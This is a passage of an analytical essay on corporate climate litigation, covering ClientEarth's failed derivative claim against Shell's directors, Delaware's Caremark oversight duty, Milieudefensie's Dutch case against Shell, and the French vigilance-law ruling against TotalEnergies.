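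English judges had kept shareholders' claims against directors within narrow limits since *Foss v Harbottle* (1843), but the Companies Act 2006 replaced most of the old rules. Carnwath (2024) explains in *ClientEarth v Shell* that a shareholder can now sue over a director's negligence even if the director gained nothing from it. Carnwath, a former Supreme Court judge, also chaired the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the reform.

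The shareholder still needs a judge's permission, which the Act divides into two stages. In the first, the judge decides whether the shareholder's evidence shows a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the other side gave no answer. The company is not yet a party and does not have to respond.

If the claim survives, the company and its directors join the case for a full hearing on permission, which must come before any trial. The judge must refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not continue the claim, or if the company has approved what the directors did. Otherwise the judge weighs several factors, including whether the shareholder is acting in good faith and what other shareholders with no personal interest think.

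ClientEarth did not get past the first stage. But Trower held that the second-stage factors mattered at that stage too, because the shareholder has to show a prima facie case both for permission and for a breach of duty. ClientEarth therefore had to answer questions about its motives and other shareholders' opinions from the start.

### What directors owe the company

Section 172 of the Act requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must have regard to matters that include long-term consequences and the effect on the environment, but they decide how much weight to give each one.

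A claim under section 172 depends on what the director believed. A director who acts on an honest but unreasonable belief does not breach the duty, though a decision may be so irrational that a judge infers the director didn't hold the belief.

Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Each director must meet the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience expected in the job, plus any additional knowledge and experience that director has. An honest director can fail this test, but only by making a decision outside the range reasonably open to the board. Two competent boards could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same gas field without either being in breach.

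### What ClientEarth asked for

ClientEarth owned 27 Shell shares, worth between £600 and £700 at the time. It sued all 11 directors, arguing that at a company such as Shell the two statutory duties necessarily included six narrower ones:

- to base judgments about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion
- to give climate risk appropriate weight
- to take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profitability in a transition consistent with 1.5°C of warming
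- to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets
- to keep those strategies reasonably within the control of present and future directors
- to take reasonable steps to comply with Shell's legal obligations

The duty to adopt strategies likely to meet Shell's targets would have mattered most for corporate climate claims, because shareholders could have used it to enforce a target the board had set voluntarily.

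ClientEarth said Shell's directors had breached their duties in three ways. First, it said their targets were inadequate because Shell had no absolute target for Scope 3 emissions before 2050, only targets for carbon intensity. Second, it said they had chosen inadequate means of cutting emissions, since Shell was building 27 significant oil and gas projects holding 2.48 billion barrels of oil and was relying on carbon capture and offsets. Third, it said they had failed to prepare a plan to make the 45% emissions cut that Dutch judges had ordered in 2021.

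The evidence that the plan didn't match the target was fairly strong. ClientEarth's *Claimant's Skeleton Argument for Permission to Appeal* cites one research organisation's estimate that Shell's emissions would have to fall by 36% between 2019 and 2030 to follow the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. Under Shell's existing plans, they would rise by 3%. If so, its 2030 emissions would be about 61% higher than the scenario allowed.

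ClientEarth asked the court to declare that the directors had broken their duties. It also wanted an injunction requiring them to adopt and carry out a lawful strategy for managing climate risk and to comply immediately with the Dutch order. It did not ask for damages.

By the July hearing, ClientEarth had narrowed its argument. It said the board had already decided that reaching net zero was in Shell's interests, so the judge only had to decide whether the directors' plan could achieve that aim, not choose a strategy for Shell.

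### Why the judge refused

Trower rejected the six proposed duties because they would have imposed absolute obligations on matters the Act leaves to directors' judgment. A duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight", for example, would have required a judge to decide how much weight was appropriate. He also rejected the narrower argument, because adopting a climate strategy does not make climate risk override everything else a board must consider. He thought judges should be as reluctant to interfere with how directors carry out a strategy as with their choice of it.

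The judge then considered the competing aims that directors have to balance. ClientEarth had to show that the directors could not reasonably have thought their actions were in Shell's interests. Its evidence dealt almost entirely with climate risk and did not explain how the directors had gone wrong in weighing that risk against Shell's other commercial concerns. ClientEarth also accepted that the directors had climate policies and targets, which made it hard to argue that they had ignored the subject.

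The lack of expert evidence made this harder still. ClientEarth's main witness, its own lawyer Paul Benson, had collected the findings of energy agencies, think tanks and other researchers. He said he was not an expert in climate science, oil price forecasting or accounting, and Trower gave his opinions very little weight. Benson also accepted that no single agreed method existed for testing whether a company's strategy fits the Paris Agreement.

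Trower thought the injunction would have been unworkable. An order to adopt a strategy that complies with directors' duties does not specify what they must do, so the parties could have kept returning to court to dispute whether each new version was good enough. A declaration would have avoided that problem, but he couldn't see what legitimate purpose it would serve. Shareholders who wanted to express a view of the directors' conduct could vote on it at a general meeting.

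Trower also doubted ClientEarth's motive. He accepted that Benson sincerely believed the claim would benefit Shell. But he inferred that ClientEarth would not have sued except to advance its own policy agenda, given its tiny holding and the size and cost of the case. He said this counted strongly against permission.

ClientEarth had little support from other shareholders. Investors with 12.2 million shares, about 0.17% of the company, supported the claim, and holders of another 12.5 million said they agreed with its arguments. Shareholders had approved Shell's transition strategy by a large majority in 2021 and a progress report on it with 80% of the vote in 2022. Sizeable minorities had backed Follow This's resolutions at the same meetings, but Trower thought those votes showed a wish for more information, not for a lawsuit. That is a fair reading, but the votes for Shell's strategy are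 equally poor evidence that shareholders thought it would reach net zero.

### The bill and the refused appeal

At the first stage, a company that takes part uninvited by the judge normally pays its own costs. Shell volunteered a long written submission signed by four barristers and also sent barristers to the hearing. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, nonetheless ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs of the whole case, leaving the amount to be decided later.

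The judge considered the case far from normal because it was bound to attract publicity and a full permission hearing would have been unusually expensive. The claim also challenged a strategy for the future rather than specific wrongdoing that had caused a measurable loss. He added that without Shell's help he might have decided a full hearing was necessary.

That remark partly supports ClientEarth's complaint that Shell was inconsistent in calling the case hopeless while saying that the judge needed its help to see why. Carnwath thinks the order sets an unfortunate precedent, because future claimants can no longer be confident that the normal rule will apply. He says that Shell could have asked to become a party, and that ClientEarth could then have sought a limit on its costs.

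On 14 November 2023, Lord Justice Newey decided without a hearing to refuse permission to appeal in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, because an appeal had no real prospect of success. His refusal ended the case. He softened one point, saying that expert evidence was needed on the facts of this case but would not be in every case. He was blunter than Trower about ClientEarth's motive, and found it hard to imagine that it held its 27 shares as an investment at all.

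### What evidence would have been enough?

Carnwath finds Trower's reasons unpersuasive. He argues that the directors had already weighed the competing considerations when they adopted the net-zero strategy, so the only remaining question was whether they had any credible policies for achieving it. The judgment doesn't answer that. He also thinks a lawyer's witness statement should have been enough at this stage, as it would be in a challenge to a local council's decision.

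He is right that Trower never decided whether Shell's plan could meet its target. But the comparison with a council helps ClientEarth less than it seems to. Parliament gives a council its powers for particular purposes, and a judge can check the council's decisions against those purposes. Shell's board had set its own target and could change it. In March 2024 it loosened its 2030 target for carbon intensity from a 20% cut to a cut of 15% to 20%, and dropped a target for 2035.

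For the same reason, a declaration might not have achieved what ClientEarth wanted. Carnwath believes the board would have felt bound to correct any breach the court declared, and he is probably right. But the board could have done so by weakening its target instead of strengthening its plan.

To make a stronger case, ClientEarth would therefore have needed evidence that the plan would harm Shell. Specialists in oil markets and valuation could have tested the new projects at a range of prices, and perhaps shown that the projects were likely to lose money on any assumptions a sensible board might make. Even then, Shell could have pointed to forecasts of higher demand. ClientEarth had scientific support for saying that new fields were incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, but such fields can still be profitable if governments miss that goal.

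ClientEarth would have had a stronger case with internal documents. If they had shown that Shell's staff warned the strategy would destroy value, and that the directors approved it without reading the warning, a judge could have found a breach without choosing between energy forecasts. ClientEarth had no such documents. Shareholders have no general right under English law to see board minutes, and the two sides exchange documents after the court gives permission for the claim to proceed.

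### Would a large investor have done better?

A pension fund with a large stake in Shell could have defended its motive for suing much more easily. Nobody could say it held the shares only to bring a lawsuit, and it would suffer a real financial loss if the directors were wrong.

ClientEarth would probably have lost even with a larger shareholding, which would not have supplied the missing expert evidence or a workable injunction. Newey held that Trower was amply justified in finding that no director acting to promote Shell's success would continue the claim, and that this finding alone was enough to dismiss it.

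Large investors also have little financial reason to sue. As with Engine No. 1's campaign at Exxon, whoever brings the claim pays for it, and the other shareholders receive most of any gain. A campaign group will bear that cost to advance its cause, but Trower held that motive against ClientEarth.

The finding on good faith has drawn the sharpest criticism. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, ClientEarth complained that the court had treated an environmental organisation as unable to act in the company's best interests. Carnwath points out that every shareholder who sues has its own purpose, and argues that ClientEarth's coincided with Shell's because it wanted the directors to carry out their own strategy.

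Trower's concern is still reasonable, because whoever brings a derivative claim controls a lawsuit that belongs to the company. If Shell had offered to settle by cutting emissions in a way that cost shareholders money, ClientEarth would have had good reason to accept. But nearly any campaign group would fail his test, however good its case, since few would sue an oil company except to further their cause. A judge could instead deal with this conflict of interest by supervising any settlement.

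Two British academics with a greater personal stake also lost. In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme*, they tried to sue the directors of the company that runs their pension scheme, partly over its lack of an adequate plan to stop investing in fossil fuels. They were members of the scheme but not shareholders of the company, so the older common-law rules applied. The Court of Appeal ruled against them in July 2023, partly because they had not shown that the company itself had suffered a loss.

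The law firm Linklaters (2023) concludes that it is now very hard to challenge a climate strategy in this way, though it notes that even a failed claim brings publicity and takes up the company's time and money. Another firm, Bates Wells, suggests that Parliament may need to change directors' duties, as the Better Business Act campaign proposes. Directors must already consider the environment under the Companies Act, so a new law would help claimants only if it required directors to treat the environment as more than a factor in serving shareholders' interests.

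### Delaware and the duty to watch for danger

Delaware law also protects directors' business decisions, and most Delaware companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. But they cannot exempt directors who act in bad faith, which includes knowingly failing to oversee the company.

The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. To win, shareholders must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored it or its warnings. The judge in that case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant to win on, and for two decades most such suits failed early.

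*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more useful to shareholders. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and shut its plants. A shareholder obtained board records and found no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board.

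A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. The company had argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed directors on operations. The judges thought this insufficient because neither fact showed that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety.

In 2021, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed. She also relied on public statements that exaggerated how closely the board had monitored safety. Directors who claimed to have made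 checks that they had not made presumably knew that they should have made them.

Both rulings came before trial, when the judge had to assume that the shareholders' well-supported allegations were true. The Blue Bell case then settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

These shareholders could use evidence that ClientEarth never had. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records before they sue. The state narrowed that right in 2025, but they can still see board minutes and papers given to the board. If several years of minutes never mention food safety, a judge can infer that the board wasn't overseeing it, without needing to understand how ice cream is made.

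A weak climate strategy rarely leaves that kind of gap in the records. Shell's directors had published targets, reported on progress and put the strategy to a vote, so by ClientEarth's account they had paid attention and made a bad decision. Delaware judges also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009, one dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses, including the claim that they had ignored warnings about the housing market. An oil company's bet on future demand looks much more like Citigroup's bet on mortgages than like selling contaminated food.

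An oil company's board could still face a *Caremark* claim over its environmental record if, for instance, it had no system for hearing about illegal methane leaks or did nothing about repeated reports of corroded pipelines. Such a claim would concern existing legal duties and immediate dangers, whether or not the company had ever promised net zero.

Directors can protect themselves by creating a committee, reading its reports and keeping minutes, but the duty doesn't guarantee that the committee will work well. Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, and in January 2024 a panel still blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight.

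## Can a court order an oil company to cut its emissions?

Directors owe their duties to the company, so ClientEarth had to argue that Shell's climate plan would harm Shell. The Dutch campaign group Milieudefensie instead sued Shell over harm to the public. In 2021 it won a court order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Appeal judges overturned the order in November 2024, although they agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court now has to decide whether the appeal judges should have specified how much Shell must cut.

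### The unwritten standard of care

Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code makes people and companies liable for unlawful acts. An act can be unlawful because it infringes someone's rights, breaks a statute, or falls short of an unwritten standard of proper conduct in society. Judges decide what that unwritten standard requires in each case. In a well-known 1965 case, a man delivering soft drinks to an Amsterdam café left a cellar hatch open, and a customer fell in. The Supreme Court considered how likely people were to overlook the hatch, how likely and how serious an accident would be, and how much trouble precautions would have been.

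Climate change fits this test poorly, because billions of people contribute to it and the damage is spread across the world. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) therefore used broader sources, including legislation, fundamental rights, earlier judgments and expert reports, to decide what the standard required of Shell.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the rights to life and to private and family life. In the *Urgenda* case in 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court held that these rights oblige the state to do its part against dangerous climate change, and upheld an order to cut national emissions by 25%. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar view of states' duties in 2024, in a case brought by a group of older Swiss women. The convention binds governments, so nobody can enforce it directly against Shell. But Dutch judges can draw on its values when they decide how a company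 should treat other people, which lawyers call the indirect horizontal effect of human rights.

International guidance addresses companies more directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, tell companies to avoid infringing human rights and to address any harm they are involved in. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has similar guidelines. In 2023 it added a climate chapter, with commentary that tells companies to set emission targets, including for Scope 3 where it applies. None of this is legally binding, but the appeal judges cited Shell's endorsement of the UN principles and the OECD's 2011 guidelines when they explained why it had a duty. Shell's voluntary commitments therefore helped to establish a legal obligation, though the judges also relied on documents that Shell had never signed.

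The 45% figure came from climate science. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that global net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. A later IPCC report put the cut at 48% between 2019 and 2030.

### The order of 26 May 2021

The district judges held Shell responsible for the emissions of the whole group, because the parent company sets the general policy for more than 1,100 subsidiaries. They said companies could not wait for governments to act. They also found that Shell's climate plans did not satisfy its duty, because they were too vague and depended too much on the pace of change in the rest of society.

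Their order covered all three scopes added together. The table gives Shell's emissions in millions of tonnes, from the appeal judgment.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 72 | 70 | 50 |
| Scope 2 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Scope 3 | 1,545 | 1,551 | 1,147 |
| – customers burning fuel that Shell produced | 593 | 564 | 319 |
| – customers burning fuel that Shell bought and resold | 681 | 708 | 559 |
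| All three scopes | 1,628 | 1,631 | 1,204 |

Shell had to achieve the required cut in emissions from the group's own activities (Scope 1), which were about 4% of the 2019 total. For emissions from its suppliers and customers, it had a "significant best-efforts obligation". The judges found that Shell had control and influence over these emissions too, through what it bought and the mix of energy it sold. Shell could take its existing commitments into account, but the obligation was still demanding, because the judges said that Shell was free to change that mix and to decide against investing in new oil and gas.

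Milieudefensie had first asked for an absolute cut of 45%. The judges allowed a net cut instead, because the scientific scenarios leave room for removing carbon dioxide from the air. They also exempted emissions covered by the EU's carbon trading system, up to the reduction that system aims for. The order took effect immediately, even though Shell appealed.

### The duty survives, the order does not

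The appeal judges agreed with much of this reasoning. They held that companies which contribute significantly to climate change, and are able to help combat it, must limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it. They noted that the EU's emissions trading system, its reporting rules and a 2024 directive on transition plans did not oblige Shell to make a particular absolute cut across all three scopes. But they did not think these laws ruled out a further duty under the general standard of care.

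Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains that, to win an order, Milieudefensie had to show both that Shell was obliged to cut its emissions by 45% specifically and that Shell was in danger of failing to do so.

The judges saw no such danger for Scopes 1 and 2. Shell's target of halving these emissions between 2016 and 2030 would leave them 48% below the 2019 level, a slightly larger cut than Milieudefensie sought. By 2023, halfway through the period, Shell had already made about 63% of the planned cut.

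Shell's published target therefore protected it in court. That protection lasts only while Shell keeps the target and stays close to it, because Milieudefensie could argue that a breach was likely if Shell dropped the target. The case thus gives Shell a limited legal reason to keep a voluntary promise.

A binding target for Scope 3 emissions was harder to justify because the scientific standard is a global average. According to New Law Journal (2024), the judges concluded that the 45% standard could not bind Shell because it does not apply to every country and business sector individually. Some sectors can cut emissions faster than others, and a percentage target for one company can discourage changes that would lower global emissions. If a power station that emits 100 tonnes from coal switches to Shell's gas and emits 50 tonnes for the same electricity, global emissions fall by 50 tonnes,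 but Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise by 50.

Milieudefensie also offered figures for the oil and gas sector alone. The judges thought the studies disagreed too much to support a specific percentage for Shell, so they dismissed the claim. They ordered Milieudefensie to pay costs of about €12,000, according to Douvartzidis in *The indirect horizontal effect of human rights*.

### Would other companies sell the fuel instead?

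The appeal judges had another reason for refusing a Scope 3 order. If Shell complied by giving up resale, other traders would take over the business and global emissions would not fall.

By Shell's own figures, it could have met the whole order without closing a well, by giving up about 55% of its trade in fuel that it bought and resold. A 45% cut from 1,631 million tonnes leaves 897 million. Shell was at 1,204 million in 2023, so it still had 307 million to cut, and the fuel it resold accounted for 559 million. But the original producers would still have pumped the oil, another trader would have sold it, and drivers would have burned it. Global emissions would have hardly changed, even though Shell's reported emissions would have fallen by 307 million tonnes.

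Selling oil fields can have the same effect. Emissions from customers burning fuel that Shell itself produced fell by 43% between 2019 and 2023, and the appeal judges said the fall was that large because Shell had sold production assets. If the new owners keep pumping, the emissions have only moved to another company's accounts. Milieudefensie asked the judges to clarify that Shell could not comply by selling assets. They declined to consider the request because Milieudefensie had not filed a cross-appeal and granting it would have left Shell worse off for having appealed.

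The argument is much weaker if Shell cuts production by leaving oil in the ground. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day and Shell withholds 1 million. The price rises until extra production elsewhere and lower consumption together make up the difference. If every 1% rise in price leads other producers to pump 0.3% more and consumers to use 0.2% less, the price has to rise by 2%. Other producers then pump about 0.6 million more barrels a day, which replaces 60% of Shell's cut. Consumers use about 0.4 million fewer, so the other 40% is a real reduction.

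In general, if *d* is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which other producers raise output, the share of the cut that is not replaced is *d* / (*d* + *s*). This share is zero only if consumers ignore the price or rivals can supply any amount at the old price. The numbers in the example are made up, and real responses are uncertain and change over time. Large exporting countries could also decide to replace more of the lost oil than the price alone would lead them to. Still, full replacement is an extreme case when a company cuts production, though it is close to what one would expect when a company cuts resale.

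Shell has also argued that an order would endanger energy supplies. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) calls this a contradiction, since there can be no shortage if other companies replace all the fuel. That is right if replacement is complete, but if other companies replace only some of the fuel, both of Shell's points can be partly true. In the example above, the 2% price rise makes fuel more expensive for consumers, which is also why they burn less.

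Fruytier and Cox (2026), lawyers for Milieudefensie, also argue in *Notes of the Oral Arguments* that anyone who shares responsibility for a danger is legally answerable for that share, even if others are not yet doing enough. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the state in *Urgenda*. A government is in a stronger position than Shell, though, because it can regulate every company in the country and so prevent a domestic rival from simply taking over the emissions. According to Milieudefensie, judges in Paris rejected TotalEnergies' version of the substitution argument in June 2026.

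### New oil and gas fields

The appeal judges took new production more seriously than resale. They accepted that new fields and pipelines can lock in future emissions. These projects cost billions and often take decades to pay off, so their owners have a strong reason to keep selling fuel until then. The judges thought oil companies should take this into account when they invest, and that Shell's plans for new fields might conflict with its duty. But Milieudefensie had asked for a cut in emissions, not a halt to drilling, so the judges did not rule on that question.

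Shell planned to spend about $100 billion on producing oil and gas between 2023 and 2030. From 2024, it planned to put 50% to 60% of its capital spending on production into fields that were not yet producing. It expected a quarter of its 2030 output to come from about 80 fields that were not producing in 2021. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, said in 2021 that its net-zero scenario needed no new fields beyond those already approved. However, the agency called the scenario "a path, not the path" to net zero.

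Milieudefensie built its second case on this part of the ruling. It warned Shell by letter in May 2025 and filed the suit in April 2026. It wants Shell to stop developing new oil and gas fields and to cut its emissions step by step between 2030 and 2050. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, a Dutch article that gives Milieudefensie's account, Shell has a stake in 700 fields it could still develop.

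An order to stop developing fields would avoid two of the problems in the first case. Judges would not need to choose a percentage, and Shell could not comply by reselling less of other companies' fuel. But other producers would still replace some of the oil. If Shell never produced a quarter of the 1.4 million barrels a day it plans for 2030, or 350,000 barrels, and rivals and consumers responded as in the earlier example, the world would use about 140,000 fewer barrels a day. The real figure would be smaller, because some of these fields have started up since 2021. The demand for step-by-step cuts after 2030 would again raise the question of which percentage applies to one company.

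Shell's *Climate Case* (2026) calls the new claim unrealistic and says it repeats many arguments that the appeal judges "fully dismissed". But the judges left open the question of new fields, so "fully dismissed" is too strong on that point. Loyens & Loeff expected Shell to file its defence later in 2026.

### The arguments at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard the first case on 22 May 2026. It cannot consider new facts. It checks whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate, understandable reasons for their findings (Insurance Journal, 2026).

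Milieudefensie says the appeal judges used different methods to decide whether Shell had a duty and how large its cut should be. They considered human rights, international guidance and the danger of emissions in deciding on the duty, but for the size of the cut they looked for scientific agreement on a percentage and went no further when they found none. Fruytier and Cox argue that the same broad sources should settle both questions.

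They add that the studies differ because of modelling choices, not because scientists disagree. Models tend to calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal, so a model that assumes very fast cuts in coal, or a lot of carbon removal later in the century, allows more oil and gas. They think a judge should reject scenarios that rely on unrealistic assumptions and choose a figure from the rest. They gave the Supreme Court the following comparison of percentage cuts by 2030 from 2019 levels.

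| Study or scenario | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Tyndall report (oil and gas combined) | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| IPCC low-demand scenario | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| IPCC 1.5°C scenarios, developed countries only | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| IPCC 1.5°C scenarios, as the institute IISD reads them | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| IPCC 1.5°C scenarios, Shell's expert's figures as Milieudefensie's expert recalculated them | 28.5% | 33.2% |
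| International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, 2023 version | 36.2% | 30.1% |

Milieudefensie derives a range of 30% to 45% from this. It supports the lower end with a rough calculation. Oil and gas produce 48% of global carbon dioxide emissions, and other sources produce 52%. If the other sources cut their emissions by 60%, global emissions would fall by 31.2%. A global cut of 45% would then need another 13.8 percentage points from oil and gas, or about 29% of their emissions.

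The figures in the last row of the table look too high. The table applies the scenario's annual rates of decline, 4% for oil and 3.2% for gas, over the eleven years from 2019 to 2030. The appeal judges reported smaller cuts by 2030 for the same scenario, 28% for oil and 23% for gas, which come from applying those rates over the eight years from 2022. World oil and gas use in 2022 was close to its 2019 level, so the smaller cuts are the fairer comparison. The minimum that all the studies support is therefore nearer 25% than 30%.

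Judges could still order the minimum, as they did in *Urgenda*, where they chose 25% from a range of 25% to 40%. This is probably Milieudefensie's best argument, because it doesn't require judges to find a single correct figure. The main difficulty is that the range in *Urgenda* was for industrialised countries, and the government itself had treated cuts of that order as necessary. A range for oil and gas depends on what share of the cuts should come from coal, farming and transport. If the models differ because of choices about how to share the burden, as Milieudefensie says, Shell can reply that politicians should make those choices.

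A low percentage would also require little of Shell. Its total emissions were 26% below the 2019 level in 2023 and roughly a third below it in 2025, at about 1.1 billion tonnes. An order to cut emissions by 30% from the 2019 level would mainly stop them from rising again before 2030. A 45% order would still require a cut of nearly a fifth from the 2025 level.

Shell argues that society will need oil and gas for a long time, that rivals would supply whatever it stopped selling, and that governments should manage the transition because they can weigh all the interests involved. It told the court that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Milieudefensie replies that governments have had 34 years since the UN climate convention, and that oil companies have spent heavily on lobbying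 to slow them down. Milieudefensie's lawyers say Shell spends about €50 million a year on political lobbying and a similar amount on influencing public opinion.

Shell has filed a cross-appeal in which, according to Milieudefensie's lawyers, it argues that liability law should not apply here at all. The ruling could therefore remove the duty that the appeal judges recognised, as well as settle the question of a percentage. In May 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to impose such obligations on BMW and Mercedes-Benz, in judgments that do not bind the Dutch judges. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) describes these as the first final judgments by a country's highest civil court in Europe on whether companies have a civil duty to cut emissions.

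Both sides filed their last written arguments on 17 July 2026. The Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Supreme Court, must then publish an opinion. Milieudefensie expected the opinion by the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027, while Chambers thought the opinion might not come until early 2027 and the ruling until the third quarter. Donovan (2026), in *Big Oil on Trial*, still described the case as pending in October, and the opinion had apparently not appeared by early December.

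If the Supreme Court overturns the appeal ruling, it may send the case to another appeal court to decide the percentage, which could easily take another year or more. An order in 2028 or 2029 to cut emissions by the end of 2030 would leave Shell little time to do anything except sell assets or trade less fuel, and neither would do much for the climate.

### What Shell did between 2021 and 2026

Shell tightened its carbon-intensity targets before the 2021 order and loosened them while the order was in force. The table shows the planned cuts, which from 2020 onwards use 2016 as the base year.

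| Announced | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | – | 20% | 50% |
| April 2020 | – | 30% | 65% |
| Early 2021 | 20% | 45% | 100% |
| March 2024 | 15–20% | Dropped | 100% |

Shell said it dropped the 2035 target because the pace of the energy transition was uncertain. In June 2023 it had also dropped its plan to cut oil production by 1% to 2% a year until 2030, saying that asset sales had already achieved the reduction and that it would now keep output steady at about 1.4 million barrels a day. High oil prices and the arrival of a new chief executive, Wael Sawan, in January 2023 probably explain these changes better than the lawsuit, but the court's order did not prevent them.

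The case may have had more influence on two other targets. Shell announced its plan to halve Scope 1 and 2 emissions in October 2021, five months after the order. In March 2024, less than three weeks before the appeal hearings began, it added an ambition to cut customers' emissions from its oil products by 15% to 20% by 2030, compared with 2021. This was an absolute figure, the kind its critics had been asking for. It left out gas, and in the same report Shell said it planned to increase liquefied natural gas sales by 20% to 30% between 2022 and 2030. The timing suggests that the litigation encouraged both targets, but shareholders were pressing for the same things, so the timing doesn't prove it.

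The fall in Shell's emissions is poor evidence that the court order worked. Emissions fell by 427 million tonnes between 2019 and 2023, but about 60% of that drop came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic and the year before the order. Much of the rest came from selling assets and reselling less fuel produced by other companies.

In November 2021, Shell announced it would move its headquarters from The Hague to London and drop "Royal Dutch" from its name. It said the move would simplify its share structure and make it easier to return money to shareholders. Fruytier and Cox cite it as an example of how easily a multinational can relocate when a country's laws become inconvenient. The announcement came less than six months after the order, but Shell had complained for years about the Dutch dividend tax, and no public evidence shows that the lawsuit was the deciding reason. The move did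 not free Shell from the case. The appeal went ahead in The Hague, where Shell withdrew its objection to applying Dutch law, and Milieudefensie also brought its second suit in the Netherlands.

Since winning the appeal, Shell has kept expanding its gas business. In 2025 it said it would keep raising its production of liquefied natural gas beyond 2030, and in April 2026 it bought a large Canadian shale producer for about $14 billion, according to Milieudefensie. Shell still has a target of net zero by 2050, but says its operating plans cannot reflect this target because they look no more than ten years ahead. It also says there is a "significant risk" of missing the target if the rest of society has not reached net zero by then.

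## What changes when the law requires a company to publish a climate plan?

In its case against Shell, Milieudefensie had to rely on an unwritten standard of care. In France, a statute has required very large French companies since 2017 to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm, called a vigilance plan. On 25 June 2026, in *Notre Affaire à Tous v. TotalEnergies*, a Paris court ruled that the oil company's plan must cover the emissions from customers burning its fuel. The court did not say how much TotalEnergies must cut those emissions.

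### The law of 27 March 2017

French politicians proposed the law after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than a thousand people. Several workshops in the building made clothes for international brands. The law's sponsors wanted to turn the voluntary UN and OECD guidance for companies into a legal duty.

The law applies to a company that employs at least 5,000 people, counting its French subsidiaries, or at least 10,000, counting its subsidiaries everywhere, for two years running. TotalEnergies has nearly 103,000 employees. The plan must set out reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. It covers harm from the company's own activities, from companies it controls, and from suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship. It has five parts:

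- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
- regular checks on subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers
- appropriate measures to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm
- a system for receiving warnings, which the company sets up with its trade unions
- a way of monitoring the measures and judging whether they work

The company publishes the plan in its annual management report, along with an account of how it carried the plan out.

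Anyone with a sufficient interest can enforce the law. They must first send the company a formal notice. If it still hasn't complied after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance and add a penalty for each day of delay. A separate article covers liability for damage that a breach causes.

The "sufficient interest" requirement kept some claimants from suing. Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026) explains that in 2024 appeal judges let four associations sue TotalEnergies because the associations' statutes commit them to protecting the environment. The judges also admitted the City of Paris, which had shown that it was particularly vulnerable to climate change, but turned away more than a dozen other local authorities.

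### Does the law reach customers' emissions?

TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. After several associations and local authorities complained that the plan ignored climate change, the company added its Scope 1 and 2 emissions to the next one. The complainants sued in January 2020 because the plan still left out Scope 3 and did not follow a path compatible with the Paris Agreement.

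The company argued that the law covers risks a company can control, and that climate change isn't one of them because it has countless causes. The public prosecutor, who joined the case shortly before the hearing, agreed that the law doesn't cover climate change. The Paris Court of Justice (2026) rejected this view and gave the word "environment" its broadest meaning. It cited reports from the parliamentary debates, which mentioned the protection of the planet and the 2015 Paris conference, and the OECD guidelines behind the law, which covered greenhouse gases. The judges added that the law requires companies to act on the harm to which they contribute, but does not hold them responsible for all the warming since the industrial revolution.

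The judges also noted that most companies covered by the law, including TotalEnergies, already listed climate risks in their plans. TotalEnergies said it had done so only for transparency. As with Shell's endorsement of the UN principles, a voluntary step helped support a legal duty, though only as a minor point.

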